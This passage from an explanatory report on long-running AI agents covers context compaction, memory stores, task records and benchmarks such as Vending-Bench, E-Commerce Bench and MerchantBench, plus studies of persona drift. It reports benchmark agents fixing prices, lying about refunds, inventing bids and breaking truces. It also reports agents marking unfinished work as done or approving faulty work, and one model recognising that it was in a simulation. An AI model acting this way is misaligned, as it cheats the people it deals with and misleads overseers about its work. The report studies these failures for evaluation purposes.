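In another of Isabella He's demonstrations, the harness compacted what the agent had read into a 2,783-token summary. A program then searched the summary for three central facts and three entries from the articles' appendix tables, and found all the central facts but none of the table entries. The successes are weak evidence because the program looked only for short strings. One was "60", the percentage of human disease genes with a counterpart in fruit flies, which could also have matched a lifespan of 60 days. The three losses are clear, and an account number is more like a table entry than a central fact.

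At 10,000 tokens a working day, the purchasing agent would reach that demonstration's threshold of 180,000 tokens after 18 working days. Suppose the model then writes this summary: "Set up the usual supplier. Ordered and paid for printer paper. The manager approves larger purchases." The summary omits the account number and the amount above which purchases need the manager's approval. It also doesn't mention that the paper is still missing, so the agent may later treat the order as complete.

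The damage from compaction depends on what else the harness keeps. If the 200-dollar limit is in the system prompt, compaction doesn't remove it. The agent can find out about the paper by checking the order again. The account number was only in the transcript, so it is the only one of the three items the office loses, and the loss will be noticed at the next order. Losing the limit would have been more serious if it had also been only in the transcript, because nothing would go wrong until the agent bought the 340-dollar chair.

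A better instruction would have the model copy account numbers, amounts and limits word for word and list everything the office has paid for but not received. In Anthropic's interface, a custom instruction replaces the default, so builders have to write the whole instruction themselves. The default instruction is to record the current state and the next steps. If someone replaces it with "preserve all account numbers", the summary may include the account number but omit the open orders. The short sample program in the guide passes only the first 200 characters of each tool result to the model that writes the summary, so an account number at the bottom of a supplier's email could never get into the summary.

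Small losses add up over a long job because each new summary replaces the one before it. Six months of purchasing would need about seven compactions at this threshold. If a detail has an independent 90 percent chance of surviving each compaction, it has about a 48 percent chance (0.9^7) of surviving all seven.

Keeping a complete log outside the context window limits the damage from a bad summary. Cloudflare wrote in April 2026 that most agents permanently discard what compaction removes. In Anthropic's Managed Agents service, however, the harness can fetch earlier events from an append-only log, according to the newsletter article *The Agentic Runtime*. With such a log, the office could correct a bad summary from the original messages if someone noticed the problem.

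Some harnesses start a new session instead of continuing on a summary. The old session writes a handoff file with the state of the work and the next steps, and the new one starts with only that file. In March 2026, Anthropic explained that it had once preferred this for programming because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early when it seemed to be approaching the end of its context window, and compaction alone did not fix the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly did not do this, so the developer removed the resets and relied on automatic compaction. Anthropic concludes that harnesses are built on assumptions about a model's weaknesses, which go out of date as models improve. An operator who changes models should therefore test the harness again. The developer first tried cutting its harness back radically and could not tell which parts had mattered, then had more success removing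 one component at a time.

### Models trained to continue after compaction

OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 as its first model trained to work across several context windows by compacting its history. The company said it had seen the model work on a single task for more than 24 hours. A month later, it said the next version, GPT-5.2-Codex, had improved further at long tasks through compaction.

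Such training could help because the model learns both to write summaries and to use them. If a task fails because the model left a file name out of a summary three context windows earlier, training on the score for the whole task can make that omission less likely. But OpenAI's published scores compare complete models, so they don't show how much this training contributes.

The benefit may also be smaller in an office than in programming. A coding agent that forgets what it changed can read the code and run the tests, but a purchasing agent that forgets a promise made to a supplier on the phone has nothing comparable to check. Staff also cannot always read what a compaction has kept. OpenAI's compaction interface returns an encrypted item instead of a readable summary, so staff would have to test the agent's behavior to find out whether the compaction kept the spending limit.

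### Notes that the model writes itself

A model with a file tool can save notes on what it expects to need and read them in a later session. The notes store exact text, so a detail such as an account number is either preserved in full or was never recorded. Anthropic's version of this tool automatically includes instructions for the model to check its notes before doing anything else and a warning that its context may disappear at any moment.

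In Isabella He's test of the tool, an agent read four of the eight articles and saved a note of about 3,000 tokens. A new session then had to compare all eight. With the note, it read only the other four, and its context peaked at 172,623 tokens, compared with 333,977 when it had no note and read all eight. In a run that combined notes with clearing and compaction, the agent reopened one of its notes right after compaction and continued from there. These were again single runs, and the task told the agent to save its findings, whereas people in an office rarely tell an agent in advance which details will matter in four months.

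Notes can fail because the model never writes them, never opens them again or writes something false. The harness can reduce the risk of unread notes by automatically loading a short file into every session. False notes are harder to prevent. Anthropic found that agents asked to assess their own work tend to praise it confidently, even when it is plainly mediocre. A progress note is partly a self-assessment, and a line that reads "paper order handled" gives little sign in a later session that it might be wrong.

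Notes also need maintenance, because months of additions can leave several partly overlapping files. *「AIエージェント基盤の構築は色々大変」 Claude Managed Agentsはどう進化しているのか* (2026), an article on the Japanese trade site @IT, describes a feature Anthropic calls dreaming. A scheduled process goes through past sessions and stored notes, looks for patterns such as recurring mistakes or shared preferences, and reorganizes the notes. Developers can let it change the notes directly or have a person review the changes first. Review seems better for changes that concern the agent's authority, because after the manager has approved every request for five months, the process might record that she prefers the agent to buy chairs without asking.

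### Retrieval from a database

When there are too many notes to read at the start of each session, the harness can store them in a database and fetch only the relevant ones. It often finds these using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. The harness computes an embedding for the agent's question and returns the records whose embeddings are closest, sometimes along with records that share keywords with the question.

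When the harness compacts a transcript, it also sends the full text to Cloudflare's Agent Memory service, which extracts facts, events, instructions and tasks and removes duplicates. The agent can also save a single item, ask a question and get an answer composed from several records, or mark a record as no longer true.

Cloudflare argues that a narrow set of operations like this is better than letting a model organize its own files, which uses tokens on storage decisions instead of the job. Anthropic's file tool does let the model organize its own files, on the view that the model is best placed to judge which facts matter in the middle of a task. Neither company supports its choice with a controlled comparison. Office staff can open a short file and correct it, while a composed answer may combine several records that they would have to check separately.

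Stale facts are the best-known failure of retrieval. If the manager raises the limit from 200 to 300 dollars and the store only ever adds records, both figures remain and match any question about spending almost equally well. Li and colleagues point out that adding without overwriting preserves the history but leaves the system to work out which record is current. Overwriting avoids the conflict but erases the old limit, which an auditor may want to see. Storing a date, source and status with each record lets the harness keep both figures and return only the valid one.

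Retrieval can also miss a correct record. When a colleague writes "Could you get me this chair by Friday?", the closest records will probably concern chairs, deliveries and that colleague, and may not include a sentence about the manager's approval. The spending limit applies to every purchase, so it belongs in every session. The supplier's account number is better suited to retrieval, because it is clear when the agent needs one and what it should search for. If agents share a store, one agent's mistake, or hostile text that it has saved, reaches all of them.

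### Structured task records

A task record has fixed fields. For the missing paper, these might be the order number, the amount paid, the expected date and the arrival date, which is still blank. The harness or a tool fills in the fields as things happen, and at the start of a session a database query lists every order the office has paid for but not received. The model doesn't need to remember that the paper is missing or think to search for it.

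Anthropic used records outside the model in the programming harness it published in November 2025. According to AI Engineer (2026), an initial session turns a vague request, such as building a copy of Slack, into a list of features, each with a flag that shows whether it passes its tests. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, which Anthropic chose because its models were less likely to improperly overwrite JSON than ordinary text. Later sessions also receive a progress file, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every version of the code.

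A record fails when it doesn't match the world. The agent may mark work as done without doing it, or the fields may have no room for what happened, as when only half the paper arrives. In its later harness, Anthropic had a separate agent check the work. Before each stage, the two agents agreed on the criteria for finished work, which numbered 27 in one stage. The checking agent then tested the work against them by clicking through the running program. At first it found real faults but talked itself into approving the work anyway, and it became strict enough only after several rounds of changes to its instructions.

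An office can often get a better check at lower cost. If only the person who unpacks deliveries can fill in the arrival date, the agent can't wrongly record that an order of paper has arrived.

### Agents that sleep between runs

A role that lasts for months needs these records because the agent is inactive most of the time. *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes a cycle in which an event wakes the agent, and the agent does its work in a "run", saves what happened and goes back to sleep. While it sleeps, it uses no tokens. Cloudflare illustrates the savings in computing capacity with 10,000 agents that are each active 1 percent of the time, so that only about 100 are running at any moment.

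Anthropic bases the design on an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox is a durable list, usually a database table. Every event source, such as incoming email or a scheduled job, adds events to the list instead of calling the agent directly. A background program takes events from the list and starts the agent's runs.

Suppose two colleagues email the purchasing agent at the same moment, each requesting a 150-dollar order from the same supplier. If each email started the agent directly, neither run would see the other's order, and together they would spend 300 dollars without approval. With an inbox that releases one event at a time, the second run finds the first order in the records. The inbox also preserves requests if the harness crashes, and it can discard duplicates, so a delivery notice sent twice does not add the paper to the stock count twice.

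Timers start the agent when an expected event doesn't happen, such as when the paper hasn't arrived by its expected date. Memory supplies the notes and task records from earlier runs. Permissions determine what the agent may do without asking, and they can enforce some rules that it would otherwise have to remember. For example, if the purchasing tool refuses orders above 200 dollars without the manager's approval, the limit still applies when a summary omits it.

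The outbox handles the agent's outgoing messages. Programmers use outboxes in other software to avoid sending a message twice after a crash. If an agent sends an order and the harness crashes before recording it, the next run will find no record of the order and may send another. With an outbox, the program saves the record and the outgoing message together, and a separate process then sends the message. Each message carries a unique number so that the supplier can recognize a repeat.

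Google's design for agents that wait relies more heavily on task records. In *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context*, Saboo and Dong (2026) build an agent that guides a new employee through two weeks of paperwork, account creation and laptop delivery. The process has six named states, from START to COMPLETED. The harness saves the current state in a database and inserts it into the agent's instructions at every step, so after a three-day wait for a signature the agent can read its position instead of inferring it from old messages. Saboo and Dong say that agents without this record often invent approvals or completed steps after a long pause, but they give no data on how often.

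They also claim that the agent can't skip a step because the states enforce the sequence. Their instructions tell the model to follow the sequence, but the tool they print for sending the welcome packet doesn't check the current state before it runs. A model that called it at the wrong time would set the process back to an earlier state. To enforce the sequence, every tool would have to check the state and refuse to act out of order.

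A single sequence of steps suits a process that everyone goes through the same way. A purchasing clerk's work doesn't follow one, because 30 orders may be at different stages and new kinds of request keep arriving. The office can still give each order its own states, from requested to approved, ordered and delivered, and let the agent decide which order to deal with next.

### What the memory benchmarks measure

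Researchers usually test memory systems by asking questions about past conversations. LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues published in 2024, has 500 questions about chats between a user and an assistant. Some test whether a system uses the latest version of a fact that has changed, or reports that the chats don't contain the answer. GPT-4o answered about 87 percent of the questions correctly when it received only the relevant sessions, and about 61 percent when it received the full history of about 115,000 tokens. This gap is the argument for retrieval, but newer models find details in long texts much more reliably than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

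On shorter histories, giving a model the full context can work better than using a memory system. LoCoMo, by Adyasha Maharana and colleagues (2024), consists of long conversations between two people, spread over as many as 35 sessions. In 2025, the developers of Mem0, a commercial memory system, used LoCoMo to compare it with a model that received each whole conversation, about 26,000 tokens. The full context scored about 73 percent, and the two versions of Mem0 scored about 67 and 68. The result is more credible because it comes from the company whose product lost. Mem0 was faster, though. Its slowest answers took about 1.4 seconds, compared with 17 for the full context.

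BEAM, which Mohammad Tavakoli and colleagues introduced in 2025, has 2,000 questions on conversations of up to 10 million tokens, too long for current context windows. Models with million-token windows did worse as the conversations grew, with or without retrieval. A system that combined retrieval, the most recent messages and a running scratchpad improved on the best alternative by 3.5 to 12.7 percent on average, depending on the model. The three benchmarks suggest that a memory system is worth its complexity mainly when the history is too long for the model to use well. A purchasing agent with a million-token window might not accumulate that much history for weeks, although the cost of reprocessing its history could justify a memory system sooner.

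Cloudflare, which sells a memory system, warns that developers can easily tune one to these tests and then see it fail in real use. A more basic problem is that the wording of a test question gives away what to look for. "What is the spending limit?" contains nearly the same words as the stored record. An agent could answer that question correctly every time and still buy a chair it shouldn't, because the request for the chair doesn't include the word "limit". The agent has to recognize that a rule applies, find it, check how much the office has already spent and write to the manager instead of the supplier.

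Errors also affect later work when an agent makes purchases, because a wrong purchase changes the budget, the stock and the records that the agent will read the next day. In LongMemEval, a wrong answer lowers the score by one point, and the next question starts from the same history.

An office can use paired tests to tell whether an agent has lost a record or is failing to use it. After a compaction, the office asks one copy of the agent what the spending limit is and sends another copy the request for the chair. If the first copy gives the right figure and the second orders the chair, the agent still has the record but isn't using it properly, so a better summary would not help. If both fail, the limit has probably been lost in storage or retrieval. For the missing paper, the office can ask one copy whether the paper has arrived and tell the other that the printer is empty.

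## Testing whether the work stays coherent over months

Paired tests check one decision at a time. An agent can pass them all in its first week and still neglect the job in its fourth month, so testing whether it stays coherent requires running it through a whole episode. Researchers usually do this with a small simulated business. Each purchase changes the stock and bank balance the agent has to work with later, and the final balance serves as a score.

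### Vending-Bench

Vending-Bench, which Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, gives an agent 500 dollars and charges it 2 dollars a day to operate a vending machine. The agent uses a search engine to look for wholesalers and orders by email. It instructs a sub-agent, which stands in for a person on site, to fill the machine, set prices and collect cash. GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies, and a formula based on price, season and weather determines how much customers buy. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row.

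With each request, the model receives only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history. It has three external stores: a scratchpad, a key-value store that returns whatever the agent saved under a given name, and a database it can search by meaning. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, with unsold goods counted at their wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task did it for five hours through a chat interface.

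| Operator | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day the window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
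| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with more than two and a half times as much as the person, but in its worst run it sold nothing. The person did better than the worst run of every model. That comparison favors the person, who had one chance to fail while most models had five. The person thought bankruptcy would be very unlikely in any repeat run, but nobody tested this.

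Most failures began when an agent treated goods as delivered on the expected date. It tried to stock them that morning, although they might not arrive until later in the day, and the sub-agent reported an error. Waiting for the delivery notice would have solved the problem, but the agents rarely did.

In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. For about 1,300 messages, o3-mini described what it was going to do instead of calling its tools. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the inventory once, before its goods arrived, and threatened the supplier with legal action every day, shortening its deadlines from 30 days to one second. In one run, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of messages, when it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to stock the machine.

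A lack of memory doesn't explain the original mistake well, because the order was recent and the agent could have checked the inventory again. The depth argument doesn't explain it either, since an order changes state only once, when it arrives. The agent's later behavior looks more like self-conditioning, because each message about a catastrophe became part of the text the model was continuing. However, the experiment did not test this.

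All the main models also used their tools much less after about day 120. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, its sales did not rise, and it tended to wait for the next day instead of working.

### The evidence on memory

GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token window than with 10,000 or 30,000 tokens, though it used its memory tools about equally often in all three cases. This suggests that a longer window doesn't necessarily help, but the evidence is five runs per setting of one small model. In the main test, only two of GPT-4o mini's five runs increased its net worth. If each run has a 40 percent chance of success, two sets of five runs with identical settings will differ by at least two successes about a third of the time by chance.

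Backlund and Petersson also compared the day each model's sales stopped with the day its context window filled. The correlation was 0.167, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their abstract, they say the lack of a clear link suggests that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits.

Nine averages are too few to support that conclusion. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 0.167 from nine points is compatible with a true value from about −0.56 to 0.75. The figure also depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 and filled its context window on day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Gemini 2.0 Pro's mean and worst results are identical to the cent, so its figures may come from a single run.

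Even a correlation of 0.81 would not show that full windows cause failure, because an agent that does more each day fills its window sooner and also has more chances per day to make a fatal mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped 51 days after its window filled, but that delay does not rule out forgetting. Old text starts to disappear only when the window is full, so a failure caused by forgetting would come some time later. Claude 3.5 Haiku's results are better evidence against forgetting, because its sales stopped an average of 24 days before its window filled.

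The external stores did not settle the question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, wrote a long summary to its scratchpad every day but never read any of them.

### Vending-Bench 2

*Vending-Bench 2*, the successor from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs, simulates a full year and scores only the final bank balance. Epoch AI, a research organization that republishes the scores, lists dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds among the added difficulties. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a secondary summary, the agent has tools for notes and reminders, and the harness trims the history at 69,000 tokens.

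The table shows average balances over the year, from a starting balance of 500 dollars. The first three come from TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* and the others from Andon Labs. The first two models date from late 2025.

| Model | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | $3,591 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,017 |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 ± 1,604 |
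| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 |

The best score has more than doubled within a year, but the ranking of models with similar scores means little. Opus 5 is $245 ahead of Opus 4.7, and both scores have margins of error over $1,000. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Andon Labs that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, though no person has been shown to earn that much. GPT-6 Astra reaches about a quarter of that estimate.

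Opus 5's 11,182 dollars is its single-player score, since Andon Labs lists the figure on the leaderboard for agents working alone. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) attributes it instead to Vending-Bench Arena, in which several agents run competing machines and can email, trade with and pay one another. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, gives separate results for the Arena round of July 24, of about 7,400 dollars for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7,000 for Opus 5 and 3,200 for Kimi K3.

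### Coherence, bargaining and ruthlessness

Andon Labs remarked in 2026 that the best models no longer struggle with coherence. It is more cautious on the benchmark's page, where it writes that frontier models handle it "with varying degrees of success". If the remark is right, something other than coherence must explain the differences between the top scores, and the results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest what that might be.

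According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 4.8 did much worse than the Opus and Sonnet models before it. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It bargained poorly and wasn't suspicious enough, which are mistakes an agent could make on its first day.

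Other faults look more like a loss of coherence. Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes, with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE". It did much better with less reasoning before each action, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the context window, since it led to more than twice as many compactions, each of which can lose details. That is plausible, but the amount of reasoning also changes an agent's decisions in other ways. Giving the model a larger window while keeping its reasoning at the maximum would test this directly.

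Misconduct may also affect the score, because the agent's instructions are to maximize its money. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview fixed prices and lied about refunds, among other things, while Opus 4.8 only fixed prices, and less often. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented competing bids, broke truces and ignored refunds while setting what was then a record.

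But misconduct is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. In the Arena, GPT-5.5 paid its customers' refunds and still made more money than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier models' behavior. According to the news aggregator Distill Intelligence, Fable 5 underperformed even though it formed price cartels in most runs.

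Results from a second simulated business make it even harder to treat the scores as a measure of coherence. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run up to four online stores for a simulated year, starting with 100,000 yuan, with five runs per model. Opus 4.7 was again the best at bargaining and avoiding fraud. Opus 4.8 was worse at both but finished with an average of 498,000 yuan, compared with 259,000 for Opus 4.7. Results varied widely between runs, but they don't suggest that Opus 4.8 is generally worse at running a business for a year. An office can expect a model's rank to depend on which skills matter most for the job.

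### A year of online selling

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) measures how steadily AI agents run an online shop, as well as how much they earn. Each agent started with 3,000 yuan, including a security deposit, and could offer 50 products at a time from a catalog of 98,843 real ones. It could act every 12 hours for a simulated year. Refunds and bad reviews arrived days after a sale, so the agent had to connect them with its earlier decisions. Eight models each ran the shop three times under each of two harnesses.

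Three people with no experience of online selling finished with 217,610 yuan on average. The best system, Qwen3.7-Max with a harness called Hermes, averaged 59,460 yuan, or 27.3 percent of the human result. A simple program, which dropped products that didn't sell and replaced them with items from the daily market report, finished with 24,480 yuan. It beat six of the 16 combinations of model and harness.

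To measure whether agents kept working, Shi and colleagues calculated the share of decision points at which each agent used at least one of the shop's tools. They did this for every 30-day stretch of the year and reported the lowest share. This minimum was 100 percent for the people and between 10.6 and 99.4 percent for the AI systems. One Kimi K2.6 agent concluded on day 104 that its shop could not recover, although it still had useful actions available. It then did nothing at 355 of the remaining 523 decision points.

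Inactivity accounts for only part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 99.4 percent with ReAct, the simpler harness, and made 7,257 tool calls to the people's 8,311, but it finished with less than a fifth of their assets. The people moved to more expensive goods as they earned more, and their range followed seasonal demand more closely. A test of this kind can't fully separate such long-term commercial judgment from coherence.

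Errors in stored notes did lasting damage. One Opus 4.8 agent recorded the false idea that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Its shop shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. A Qwen3.7-Max agent misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots with 83 days left. It corrected the mistake only after day 285.

Fan and colleagues tested whether agents improve with experience. They compared what an agent paid for repeat orders of an item with the lowest price the same honest supplier had already given that agent. For 16 of the 18 models, repeat orders were more expensive relative to that lowest price than if the agent had paid the same prices in random order. Each agent could keep 20 notes outside its 128,000-token context window, but only 2.1 percent of all tool calls involved the notes.

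Fan and colleagues suggest that the harness may have deleted the earlier price, that the agent may not have written it down, or that fixed weights may prevent a model from improving through practice. Their experiment can't tell these causes apart. The top model on this measure, Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, comes from the team that built the benchmark, so an independent repeat would be useful.

Some agents also lost track of money they already had. Their bank accounts were overdrawn on 177 mornings across the 90 runs, and ten such mornings in a row meant bankruptcy. On 66 of those mornings, the agent could have covered the shortfall by transferring money already in the shop's online wallet.

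### Real shops

Simulated customers follow a formula, and Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 often recognized that it was in a simulation. An agent may behave differently with real customers, which is one reason to test it in a real shop.

IntuitionLabs describes Project Vend as a collaboration between Anthropic and Andon Labs in which an AI agent ran a small shop. According to TechRadar, the agent offered to see customers face to face and described the blazer and tie it would have on. It also promised refunds that it never processed. The claim to have a body is an example of persona drift. The failure to process the refunds is a coherence problem, because a promise made in conversation has no later effect unless the agent or the harness turns it into a task.

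By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Agents decided what to stock, how much to charge and which suppliers to use, and customers could send them requests on Slack, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). People restocked the machines for a fee when an agent asked. *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel* reports that an agent with 1,000 dollars at a newspaper office ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ran out of money, even though a second agent was acting as chief executive.

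More recent agents have taken on larger businesses. Distill Intelligence reports sales of 44,000 Swedish kronor by Mona, one of Andon Labs' retail agents. Mona also lost money on a publicity event. It is hard to tell from sales alone whether the business was profitable or how much help the agent had.

A real shop exposes the agent to customers who bargain, joke and try to get things for free, but nobody can rerun the same month with another model or a longer context window. If the shop does badly, its owner can't easily tell whether the agent was incoherent, the customers were unusually demanding or the staff helped too little. Real shops are therefore better for discovering new kinds of failure than for measuring how often they occur.

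### Running such a test

An office can test its purchasing agent with six months of simulated emails, orders and deliveries. Suppliers' replies have to be generated during the test rather than replayed from old correspondence, because they depend on what the agent writes. Fan and colleagues use fixed rules to set a supplier's prices and decide whether it accepts an offer, and use a language model only to write the message. Differences between runs then come mainly from the agent's actions, whereas suppliers in the first Vending-Bench could be generous in one run and not in the next.

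Five runs are too few to rule out a serious problem. An agent that fails in 45 percent of runs would pass all five about one time in 20. Thirty runs without a failure would be good evidence that the failure rate is below about 10 percent. To reduce the cost, the office can save the transcript, notes and simulated stockroom after three months and start several copies from that point. It should do this with more than one original run, because copies of the same run share their first three months.

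The office should look at the worst runs as well as the average. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.5 had the third-highest average, 702,000 yuan, but two of its five runs went bankrupt on day 17. GLM 5.2, at its "high" setting, averaged 301,000 yuan and never went bankrupt. Many offices would prefer the second result. The worst result tends to get worse with more runs, so a fair comparison needs the same number of runs for each model and the share of runs that failed.

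The right measure of activity over time depends on the job. A purchasing agent has good reasons to do nothing on a quiet day, so counting its tool calls would reward pointless work. The office can instead track the share of requests due each week that were answered on time. If that share falls from 98 percent in the first month to 80 percent in the fifth, the agent is neglecting its work, even if the budget still looks healthy.

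To test recovery, the harness can add a false line to the agent's notes on day 20 saying that the printer paper has arrived, while a second copy of the agent continues from the same point without that line. The test measures how many days pass before the agent's records match the stockroom again, how much the error costs and whether other work suffers. The agent must have some way to discover the truth, such as a stock count. A delivery that comes a few hours late is another good test, since such delays ruined so many of the vending runs.

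The office should repeat the planted error on day 100. If recovery takes much longer than before, the tests suggested earlier for a long context window can help find the cause.

### Crediting the architecture

Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the architectures of their models, so Claude and GPT scores can't support claims about transformers or recurrence. Moonshot AI publishes the architecture of Kimi K3, the hybrid described earlier. K3 finished E-Commerce Bench with 265,000 yuan, compared with 70,000 for Kimi K2.6. But K3 differs from earlier Kimi models in size and training as well as architecture, and any of these differences could explain the improvement.

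The harness can matter as much as the model. With the same weights, Qwen3.7-Max earned nearly three times as much in MerchantBench using Hermes as it did using ReAct. Hermes summarizes old text differently, but it also adds tools for planning, running code and saving procedures, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of memory alone. The size of the difference is also uncertain, because each combination of model and harness had only three runs and the results for Qwen3.7-Max with Hermes varied widely.

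These tests also give a recurrent model little chance to show an advantage. Vending-Bench 2 reportedly limits the context to 69,000 tokens and E-Commerce Bench to 128,000, while MerchantBench's ReAct harness cuts the history to 30,000 tokens whenever it reaches 160,000. After such a cut, a hybrid model loses the deleted text just as a transformer does, because the server has to rebuild the model's recurrent state from the text that remains.

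A controlled test would compare an open transformer with a hybrid converted from it, after giving both the same further training on agent work. Each model would do the same simulated job at least 30 times, with the same tools and notes and a context window long enough for the whole episode. Repeating the job with a short window would show whether any difference between the models depends on the long history. If the hybrid recovers from planted errors faster than the transformer only when both have the full history, its architecture is a likely reason. If it also recovers faster with the short window, the conversion or the further training may have changed something other than its memory.

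## Testing whether the model keeps its role

An agent can keep the stockroom full for six months while its behavior drifts from what the office asked for. The bank balance may not show this drift, since some agents in the vending simulations earned money by breaking rules. The office has to test for drift directly, and drift can take several forms.

Persona drift is a gradual change in a model's manner or character. The purchasing agent might begin the year with short, polite emails to suppliers and by June be joking with them and saying it has always loved their products. Goal drift is a gradual change in what an agent pursues. After months of haggling, it might order 40 boxes of toner because the unit price is low, although the office needs three. A forgotten instruction leaves the agent's manner and aims unchanged, but the 200-dollar limit has dropped out of its context window or no longer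 affects its output.

An agent that orders the 340-dollar chair without asking could fit any of the three descriptions. It may have forgotten the spending limit, may now put fast service above the budget, or may have become too friendly with colleagues to refuse them. To narrow down the cause, the office can restate the limit in a copy of the transcript, just before the request. If the agent then asks the manager, it had probably forgotten the limit or the limit had stopped affecting its choices, although a reminder can also restrain an agent whose goal has drifted. If it still orders the chair, forgetting is not the problem.

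### Eight rounds of self-chat

In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other under different system prompts. One prompt was "Always reply in French." For each round, the researchers replaced the other chatbot's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and used a program to calculate how likely the reply was to be in French. They kept the test replies out of the conversation so that testing could not affect it.

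The researchers wrote 100 prompts, each with its own scoring program, and averaged the results of 200 conversations. LLaMA2-chat-70B, a Meta model from 2023, followed its prompt less and less over eight rounds. It also began to follow its partner's prompt, which it could only have picked up from the partner's messages.

They hypothesized that attention to the system prompt decays. The attention weights over all earlier tokens add up to 1, so the prompt's share is easy to calculate. If attention were spread evenly, a 100-token prompt would get 10 percent of it in a text of 1,000 tokens and 1 percent in a text of 10,000. In LLaMA2-7B, a smaller version of the model, the share instead stayed almost constant while the model wrote a reply. It dropped sharply between turns, after the partner had added its text, so length alone can't explain the loss.

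Li and colleagues note that they observed attention decay and drift together, which does not prove that one causes the other. Increasing the model's attention to the prompt balanced stability and general performance better than two other remedies did, which gives some support to the hypothesis that attention decay causes drift. But the models are several generations old, and LLaMA2-7B, which was used for the attention measurements, could take only 4,096 tokens. The study's lasting contribution is its method of asking set questions outside the main conversation.

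### A direction for the assistant persona

A model represents each token, at every layer, as a long list of numbers called activations. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction in these numbers that separates the usual assistant from other characters. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters, including a reviewer, a bard and a ghost. For each character, they asked 240 questions under each of five prompts, which produced 1,200 replies. An AI judge removed replies that didn't express the character, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest. They also averaged the activations of replies the model gave in its default manner. The Assistant Axis is the default average minus the average of the fully played characters.

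A reply's position on the axis is the dot product of its average activations with this direction. A lower value means the model is further from its usual assistant persona. The researchers also changed the activations directly to check that the axis affects behavior. When they instructed a Qwen model to act as a debugger and pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

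Next, other AI models played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Each tested model had 100 conversations on each of four subjects with each simulated user. The models stayed near their usual position when helping with coding or writing, but all three moved well away from it in conversations resembling therapy and in philosophical ones about AI.

The content of the latest user message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 percent of the change from the previous reply. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept models close to the assistant end. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved them away. Coding conversations consist mostly of practical requests, which probably explains their stability. In models that have not yet had assistant training, the axis also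 promotes helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. A practical request may therefore lead the model to adopt the kind of character who would normally answer it.

If the latest message matters this much, movement away from the assistant end is partly reversible. Qwen, told to play a broker of inside information, moved back towards that end after a series of ordinary how-to questions, and then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This is encouraging for a purchasing agent, which mostly receives messages about orders and invoices. A colleague who writes about a divorce while asking for a chair is a harder case, and companion systems receive such personal messages routinely.

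Lu and colleagues also limited how far a model could move. If h is the list of activations, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the lowest position allowed, the adjustment is:

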